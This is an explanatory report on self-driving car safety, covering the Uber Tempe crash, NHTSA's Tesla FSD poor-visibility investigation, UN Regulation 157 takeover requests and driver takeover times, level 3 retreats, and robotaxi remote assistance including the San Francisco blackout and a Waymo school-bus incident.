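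Uber added the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In an emergency, the delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Hard braking no longer could, so the system planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

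This design left the emergency to the operator, who was watching a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. By contrast, the system warned the operator in advance when the car was about to leave its mapped area, a handover that was not urgent.

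The Volvo had another fallback, its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled this whenever it was driving the car. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the braking would probably have performed less well in reality.

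After the crash, Uber made three changes that didn't require better sensors or a more accurate classifier. It kept each object's history when the object's classification changed, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

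### Whether a Tesla notices that its cameras are impaired

Uber's car detected the pedestrian but mishandled the detection. In its investigation of Tesla, the US regulator suspects a fault at an earlier stage, where the system may not detect that its cameras can no longer see the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. FSD relies only on cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began phasing out radar for this purpose in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

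NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect that conditions such as glare and airborne dust had impaired visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency also found crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

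Tesla started developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It has also said that a newer way of processing the camera signal eliminates the glare problem, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had it. The agency believes it may be missing some crashes because limits in Tesla's data prevented a consistent search for them.

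In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, many about confidence and deferral (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asked what confidence value triggers each alert, how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, and how much time then passes before it warns the driver or switches itself off. It also asked for the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms for the software that detects poor visibility. Like a medical screening model, that software is a classifier with a threshold. If Tesla raises the threshold to avoid needless warnings, more drivers will enter fog or glare without a warning.

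The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even if the system detects the problem in time, the driver still has to notice the alert. Another question is about public statements that could make drivers less attentive, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In October, the investigation was still at the engineering analysis stage and covered about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect. Using the nine crashes to compare FSD with human drivers or other systems in poor visibility would require figures for the distance driven in those conditions.

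### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

One of NHTSA's requests is for material related to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The industry has argued about those limits for years. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* contrasts Waymo's driverless taxis, which use lidar and radar, with Tesla's Cybercab, which has eight cameras and no lidar or radar.

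Most of Tesla's rivals favour several kinds of sensor. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net", including in extreme weather. Fortune (2025) also reported that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has called lidar "mission critical". Sterling Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme and is now at General Motors, points out that radar measures relative speed directly and can still work when fog, dust or low sun impairs a camera, according to Playtech.ro's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*. Like Tesla, these companies all have a commercial interest in the approach they have chosen.

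Musk argues for cameras partly because they make cars cheaper, which could spread the technology further. Supporters also argue that because people drive using their eyes, a car should be able to drive using cameras and good enough software. Another argument is that extra sensors can disagree, and software may resolve the disagreement wrongly. The fusion example shows that this can happen, and Uber and Volvo switched off a working safety system partly because two radars and two sets of braking commands might conflict.

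The Tempe crash gives some support to each side. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but she is visible in the forward camera's recording for only about the last two seconds. Radar therefore gave the system more than three extra seconds of warning, which the software failed to use. More sensors don't guarantee a safer car, but the faults in Uber's software could be fixed, whereas no software could have recovered details that the camera hadn't recorded.

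A second kind of sensor also helps a car judge how confident to be in its perception. If radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the car has evidence that its camera may be impaired. A car with only cameras has to judge their condition from the same images that glare or fog has spoiled. Overlapping cameras help if one lens is dirty, but much less if fog affects them all. This is a strong argument for keeping radar or lidar in a car that drives without supervision, although it doesn't show that cameras alone can never be safe enough.

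### What the ISO standards ask

The NTSB found that Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Traditional safety engineering concentrates on parts that break, the subject of an older standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It also covers misuse a maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

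Under ISO 21448, makers should look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in a sensor or algorithm. Examples include low sun and a person pushing a bicycle across a road. If the risk is too high, the maker can improve the system or restrict where and when it operates. The maker then has to test the system in known dangerous situations, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring the cars on the road.

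ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for systems that use AI. Under it, makers should set safety requirements for the AI components, check that the training and test data suit the conditions in which the car will drive, and assemble evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a pedestrian detector, this evidence could include separate miss rates for fog, rain and darkness.

Neither standard sets a maximum calibration error or a confidence level below which a car must slow down. The maker chooses its own measures and has to justify them.

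## Handing control to the driver

When a level 3 car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it signals a person, who may be watching a film, to start driving within seconds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for this handover. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The speed limit for these systems was originally 60 km/h. In January 2023 it rose to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safe stopping place.

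### What triggers a takeover request

Regulation 157 requires the car to issue a takeover request (or transition demand) for planned events, such as its motorway exit. The request has to come early enough that the car could still stop before that point if the driver did nothing. For unplanned events, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry, the car has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. It also has to do this when it detects any failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation's requirements.

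The driver can also trigger a takeover request, for example by leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the seat belt. The car also has to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it can't confirm two signs, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. A driver can therefore watch a film on the car's screen but can't sleep.

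Like the SAE standard, the regulation does not list low confidence as a trigger, although the manufacturer could include it among the situations it has to declare. The regulation also requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control. This is hard to do, given that the YOLO detectors' calibration error gave little indication of their failures at night.

### From the first signal to a stop

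Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects roadworks and the driver does not respond. The table shows what happens if the car keeps its speed until it starts slowing to a stop.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and turns off films and games on its screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include vibration | 144 m |
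| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and starts a minimal risk manoeuvre | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. In the minimal risk manoeuvre, it should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so stopping takes at least another 163 metres. The car stops on the shoulder if it can get there safely, and otherwise in its own lane.

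Under the regulation, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before it starts the manoeuvre. This does not guarantee the driver ten seconds' notice of a hazard. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately, and if a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve by itself, even during a handover. The car therefore has to deal with sudden problems itself, with the driver as the fallback for those that develop slowly.

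To take over, the driver has to notice the signal, look up, get into position, work out what the traffic is doing and choose a response. The system switches off if the driver steers, or if they brake or accelerate while holding the wheel. After a takeover request, holding the wheel is enough to switch it off, but only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from their gaze. The car is not allowed to then switch to a level 2 mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, so the driver gets the whole driving task at once, although emergency braking stays on.

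### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Take-over time was the time from the request to take control, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry.

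The next table compares conditions within the same experiments. The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| A request, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
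| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A request with sound, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The effect of practice suggests that many experiments underestimate how long an ordinary driver would take to regain control. In two simulator studies at Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), each participant took control nine times, and every request to do so came within a minute of the car starting to drive itself. Someone who has used a level 3 car for months without such a request would be far less prepared.

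Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied handovers in which nothing was going wrong. According to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the 26 participants, driving at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h), took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were busy with another task were slower, and their times varied more.

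Under Regulation 157, a car could have started to stop long before the slowest of these drivers responded. A real emergency would probably have made them faster. Still, the researchers seem right to advise designing for the whole range of response times (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that average takeover times leave out people who never responded.

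Takeover times from real cars can look much shorter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These figures may be a poor guide to how quickly level 3 customers take over if, as seems likely, most came from test drivers who were already watching the road.

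### Touching the controls and driving well again

Drivers can have their hands back on the wheel before they understand the situation. Liang and colleagues therefore count a takeover from the first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They cite evidence that the time drivers take to get physically ready varies little between situations, perhaps because it is mostly reflex.

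Even a deliberate action may be bad. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues at 120 km/h, drivers given five seconds' warning responded after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds responded after 2.9. Even the drivers given seven seconds were poorly aware of their surroundings. Zhang and colleagues cite this experiment among those in which short warnings led to fast but dangerous braking or steering, so a fast takeover can be a sign of danger.

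Researchers recommend warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover time from these recommendations and found that drivers would have about 6 seconds left after a first response of 2.65 seconds. The total of 8.65 seconds is just under the ten seconds in Regulation 157, but it is an average, so it gives little protection to slower drivers. Researchers also disagree about what makes a takeover good. Some give higher ratings to drivers who stay further from a collision, which drivers can do by braking so hard that the ride becomes uncomfortable.

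### Why confidence has to look ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h in clear air towards a bank of fog 360 metres away. Its detector has 99% confidence in the vehicles it has found and is right about 99% of them, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But that confidence describes only the current image, so it gives no warning of the fog. By the time the confidence falls, the car may already be in the fog with a driver who needs several more seconds to take over.

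A takeover request depends on a forecast of whether the system will still be able to drive safely in ten seconds. Engineers can test the forecast's calibration by collecting all the moments when it gave a 99% chance of safe driving and counting how often the system was still within its limits ten seconds later. A detector can pass the ordinary calibration tests and still be useless for making this forecast.

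The car's sensors may not reach far enough to make the forecast. Suppose they reliably detect a stopped lorry at 250 metres. At 130 km/h, the car would reach it in 6.9 seconds. The car needs 130 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it has to start braking within about 3.3 seconds. This is barely longer than the average takeover time, so the car has to handle the lorry itself. Regulation 157 requires makers to base the top speed on the forward detection range.

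Other information can give earlier warning. A map shows where a divided road ends, and a weather service or a car further ahead can report fog. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers work on longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, since new kinds of warning signal may speed up drivers' responses only slightly. Slowing down also helps, because a car at 80 km/h takes 16 seconds instead of ten to cover the same 360 metres.

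### False alarms against late alarms

The further ahead a car forecasts, the more often it will be wrong. Suppose it makes 10,000 forecasts, and trouble follows ten of them. The table compares an early request for the driver to take over with a late one, using invented error rates.

| When the car asks | Real problems it catches | Needless requests | Share of requests that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
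| 10 seconds ahead | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 3 seconds ahead | 9 | 10 | 47% |

The late request is far more likely to be needed, but many drivers would not have control in time. If a missed or late request does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless one, the car should request a takeover whenever the probability of trouble is above about 0.1%, even though nearly all its requests could then be needless.

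That calculation gives every false alarm the same weight, but a driver who has had 20 needless requests may ignore the next one. Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts, who warn that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and not respond. The review concludes that takeovers improve as warnings get longer, then get worse once warnings are unnecessarily long. It does not establish where that point is, and in one study older drivers preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one.

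Liang and colleagues propose adapting the warning to the driver:

warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer.

A driver with a phone in one hand would then get an earlier request than one with free hands. Sensors in the wheel and pedals are already a good way to tell whether the driver is physically ready, but measures of mental state, such as heart rate, are less proven. The buffer also has to cover errors in the prediction.

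The car can also respond to weak evidence without involving the driver. For example, it could slow down when the probability of trouble reaches 1% and ask the driver to take over only at 10%. Slowing down needlessly wastes a little time, but it doesn't lead the driver to ignore requests to take over.

### Showing drivers the car's uncertainty

A car could show its uncertainty all the time, instead of alerting the driver only when it needs help. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*. In a simulator, 59 Swedish drivers travelled through snow in a self-driving car. Only one of the two groups saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. Drivers with the display trusted the car less and took over faster when they needed to, although they also spent more time looking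 away from the road.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the driver–automation interaction*, showed some drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, those drivers kept a larger safety margin, measured as the time left before a collision. They also understood better that the system could fail. In this experiment, drivers trusted the system more when it had the symbol.

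The opposite effects on trust need not conflict, because the aim is for trust to match the car's reliability. A driver might trust a car less in snow but more in general because it shows when it is uncertain. Drivers took over better in both experiments, but simulators let researchers make the displayed uncertainty match the trouble ahead. If a real car's detector gave a wrong result with high confidence, the display would reassure the driver just before the failure.

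Later results were less encouraging for displays at the edge of the driver's view, such as strips of light showing the automation's status. Zhang and colleagues found that these displays had almost no effect on average takeover time. They may still help drivers understand the situation, which takeover time does not measure. At level 3, a driver absorbed in a film may not look at the display at all, so it can supplement a takeover request made by sound or vibration but can't replace it.

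### When the car does not ask

Drivers of level 2 cars, such as those with Tesla's supervised system, have to notice the car's mistakes as well as correct them, as Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* points out.

Level 2 drivers appear to take over faster than level 3 drivers in experiments. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model estimates an average takeover time of 1.62 seconds at level 2 and 2.15 seconds at level 3 in otherwise similar conditions. The difference makes sense if level 2 drivers are watching the road. But a driver who never notices the problem has no takeover time, so the average leaves out the most dangerous failures. The operator in Tempe looked up too late, and drivers in the crashes behind the Tesla investigation got little or no warning. Clinicians have a similar difficulty when software leaves a cancer unmarked.

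### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Stellantis has joined BMW and Mercedes-Benz in retreating from level 3.

| Maker | System | Position in 2026 | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Drive Pilot | Not in the updated S-Class or EQS | Weak demand, high production costs |
| BMW | Personal Pilot L3 | Dropped from the updated 7 Series | High costs, few situations in which drivers could use it |
| Stellantis | Part of STLA AutoDrive | Shelved before any sales | Cost, technical difficulty, uncertain demand |

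Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. At first it worked only in heavy traffic at up to 60 km/h, and the German limit later rose to 95 km/h. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reports that the American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Owners paid $2,500 a year on top of the price of the hardware. Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, now says the system came too early and gave customers too little benefit.

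BMW introduced its system in 2024. Interia reports that the company cites the cost of developing it and meeting regulations, while *Nach Mercedes* (2026) adds that drivers could use it in only a few situations. Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its system was ready, but never brought it to market, according to the Chinese report *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (快科技, 2026).

The difficulty of handing over control may help explain why these systems were limited. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* lists it among the technical obstacles, because the car has to keep driving safely for several seconds in uncertain conditions. At 64 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres in ten seconds, half as far as it would at 130 km/h, so its sensors can have a shorter range. But that speed is too low for most motorway journeys. Mercedes is developing a successor for speeds of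 up to 130 km/h and more kinds of weather, which would make the system more useful and the handover harder. Mercedes has not given a release date.

New rules may reduce the cost of approval. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which its officials expect to take effect in January 2027, according to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under one of the two agreements, a maker can sell an approved car in the other member countries without further checks. China is also drafting mandatory standards for levels 3 and 4 with stronger requirements for user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Training could matter more than another warning light, since drivers in Zhang and colleagues' analysis were a second faster at their second takeover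 than at their first.

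## Asking a remote human for help

A driverless taxi has no driver to warn. When its software can't resolve a situation on the road, it can send a question to remote assistance staff, who may be in another state or on another continent. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how they use these staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the replies with a critical report at the end of March.

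All the companies except Tesla replied that their helpers advise the vehicle and do not drive it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the letter from a company that runs driverless lorries, compares a helper to a dispatcher who gives a human lorry driver information. Waymo, which runs more than 3,000 driverless taxis in six US cities, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, whereas its helpers respond only when a car contacts them and then move on to another car.

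### From question to answer

A Waymo taxi approaching roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern might send a question, such as which lane the cones are closing. Software assigns it to an available helper with the right training. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the helper sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The helper can answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

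The car does not have to follow the advice. In an example from Waymo's letter, a helper suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route. The car also keeps control while it waits for an answer, which takes "a matter of seconds" on average. It keeps using its sensor data, and Waymo states that cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a helper replies. If the connection fails, the car looks for a safe place to pull over.

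A Waymo car may send a question whenever more context could help, even if it could confidently proceed without an answer. The number of questions therefore depends partly on how often the software is stuck and partly on how cautious Waymo wants its cars to be.

Other companies divide the work differently. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl and send the helper a proposed plan to approve or change. May Mobility's helpers can approve a move that the car isn't normally allowed to make. If no helper responds, Aurora's lorries are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by themselves, such as pulling off the motorway.

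### Advice or remote driving

Tesla's helpers have more options, including small movements forwards or backwards, route changes and system reboots, according to Tesla's letter. As a last resort, a helper can also take direct control of the car, but only if it is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h). The helper can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says it allows this so that a car stuck in a dangerous position can move without waiting for staff or emergency services.

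Waymo has a much more limited tool for a car that has stopped partly on the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained helper can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the traffic lane. By February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training. In other cases, Waymo may need a person at the scene to move the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who drove a Waymo from near a shooting into a car park while in contact with the company. Waymo said the episode took under three minutes.

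Signal delay is more serious for remote driving than for advice. If video reaches the helper 150 milliseconds late and the helper's command takes another 150 milliseconds to reach the car, a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time, plus the distance it covers while the helper reacts. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla requires a good connection before its cars accept commands, but did not disclose the delay. Its low speed limit is a sensible protection, because a car at 10 mph can stop within a few metres.

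### What the companies disclosed and withheld

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines. The table compares the seven companies, using their letters and later correspondence with Markey's office. The delays listed are one-way signal delays.

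| Company | Where the helpers work | Signal delay | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the unused shoulder tool |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
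| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |

Markey's report criticises Waymo's overseas staffing for adding delay and for relying on people with Philippine driving licences. The delay seems the weaker objection, because at 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds but about 14 metres in each second the helper spends watching the video and deciding. The licences are a fairer concern, because road rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that it trains these helpers in local road rules and leaves the most difficult work, such as dealing with collisions and the police, to a team in the United States.

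All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure of performance, since cars resolve most of them unaided. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That shows progress on one kind of problem, but the total number of requests could still have risen.

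The staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on how often helpers answer the cars. If each answer took 20 seconds, 70 helpers could give 210 answers a minute. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 400 miles a minute, so the rate could be anything up to about one answer every two miles. A city needs a much better estimate to know how the service would cope in an emergency.

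### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. But the cars sometimes asked a helper to confirm that crossing was safe, a precaution dating from the company's early deployment.

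Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but acknowledges that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

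SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gives a harsher account. It says more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two of them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

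City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and said that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline for emergency services. City officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. They also objected to firefighters and police having to move the company's cars, and Waymo agreed that it relied on them too much. But the company would not disclose how long the cars had blocked traffic, the ratio of helpers to cars, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

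Before Waymo published its explanation, *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, suggested three possible causes. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connection, the cars might have rejected the helpers' advice, or Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting requests when there were too many. Waymo's explanation fits the third. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have needed to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car's request separately could easily miss that order.

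Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a live lane should count as level 4. Smith argues that level 3 may be more accurate if the car simply pauses where a human driver would not. The level 3 label would be awkward, though, because the car has nobody in the driver's seat.

### Why doubt that arrives all at once breaks the system

Seventy helpers could be plenty on most days and far too few in a blackout. The number of busy helpers is the number of questions per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. The rates used here are assumptions because Waymo does not publish its own.

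| Assumed situation | Questions per minute | Helpers needed | Share of 70 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cars each ask every 30 minutes, 20 seconds per answer | 100 | 33 | 48% |
| 1,000 of the cars ask every 5 minutes instead | 267 | 89 | 127% |
| The same, but each answer takes 40 seconds | 267 | 178 | 254% |

On an ordinary day, the questions have unrelated causes, so random variation largely cancels out. One car may have a delivery van in its lane while another, miles away, has a fallen branch. The number of busy helpers would usually stay between about 27 and 39, and the chance of needing all 70 at once would be practically zero. From these figures, a manager might reasonably conclude that the company had twice as many helpers as it needed.

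A blackout makes a thousand cars uncertain at the same time, so the cars that need help are not offset by others that don't. If 267 questions arrive each minute and remote operators can answer only 210, the backlog at first grows by 57 a minute. It eventually levels off because waiting cars don't send new questions. If each car drives for another 5 or 30 minutes after an answer before asking again, about 300 cars are waiting at any moment, each for roughly a minute and a half.

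That might be tolerable, but blocked junctions are also harder to assess than ordinary ones. If each answer takes 40 seconds, more than 1,200 cars are waiting, for about 12 minutes each. Doubling the time per answer makes the wait about eight times as long. Waiting cars can also block others, which then need help too.

This risk barely shows up in a yearly average. If a blackout like the one in the table lasted six hours and happened once a year, it would raise the average from 100 questions a minute to about 100.1. Growth does not solve the problem, because a company with 6,000 cars and 140 helpers would have the same shortage if a third of its cars were affected.

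Waymo's main remedy is for its cars to send fewer requests for help. A software update gives them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Similarly, under the deferral rule of Saketos and colleagues, a system accepts more of its own answers as the queue for experts grows. Whether Waymo's change is safe depends on how often helpers used to correct the cars at dark junctions, but the company does not disclose the share of requests in which a human's input changes the car's plan.

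Not every dark junction works as a four-way stop, because police directed traffic at some of them during the blackout. A car that crosses decisively has to notice the officer. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over problems with closed motorway lanes and manually controlled junctions, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*.

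Even if cars asked fewer questions, requests would still surge at times. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo described a new triage system that handles the most urgent problems first. According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, transfers requests to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. Reducing the fleet is probably the most dependable of these measures because it is faster than finding and training more staff, but the company has to do it before the cars get stuck.

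### When the helper gives the wrong answer

Helpers who answer quickly can still be wrong. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, so Texas law required oncoming traffic to stop. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A helper in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

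Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but the car was doing the right thing until it received the helper's answer, so deferral can make a decision worse. The helper was in the United States, so the overseas staffing that Markey criticises cannot explain the mistake.

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but he argues in his report that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The protection probably works better against a dangerous path than against a wrong answer. If a helper proposes a path that a cyclist is about to cross, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. Rejecting a wrong answer is much harder when the car asked the question because its software could not determine the answer. Unless the software also gives its own evidence some weight, a single "No" from the helper can determine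 what the car does.

Even a low error rate would produce many wrong answers in a large fleet. If helpers gave 100 answers a minute and got one in 200 wrong, they would make 30 mistakes an hour. Most would be harmless, such as a wrong answer about whether a car's seats are clean. For questions where a mistake could kill someone, a company could require two helpers to agree, as most European screening programmes require two readers for a mammogram. The delay would have mattered very little for the empty taxi in Austin.

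Waymo suspends helpers from live work after a mistake until they have had more training, and retrains all helpers every six months. It measures their performance by correctness and handling time. Accuracy and speed can conflict, especially when a queue has formed and helpers can shorten it fastest by looking less carefully.

### Other school bus incidents

The Austin case was one of a series. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus and passed close to children getting off. Tanya Topka, head of the agency's defects office, later wrote to Waymo about a letter listing 19 incidents in Austin. Waymo filed a recall in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect as cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted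 its stop arm.

Waymo finished installing the corrected software on 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall, but the incidents continued. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. The agency found that most of the incidents it identified happened after the correction, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

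The correction did not eliminate the problem, but the count alone is not enough to tell whether it helped. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when the first investigation opened and more than four million by February 2026, so they would have met more school buses. Some of the later incidents may also have had a cause that better perception software would not fix. The helper's answer on 12 January suggests this, but that is the only incident in which the NTSB has described a helper's role.

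Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, notes that there were no collisions and that human drivers in the Austin district used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need the number of violations per thousand school buses each group meets.

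### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, so companies largely set their own. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. In 2023 an industry group published a guide that limits helpers to giving information and advice. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo and found that its policies and practices complied with the guide. Such an audit can check training and procedures, but it does not show how often helpers answer wrongly.

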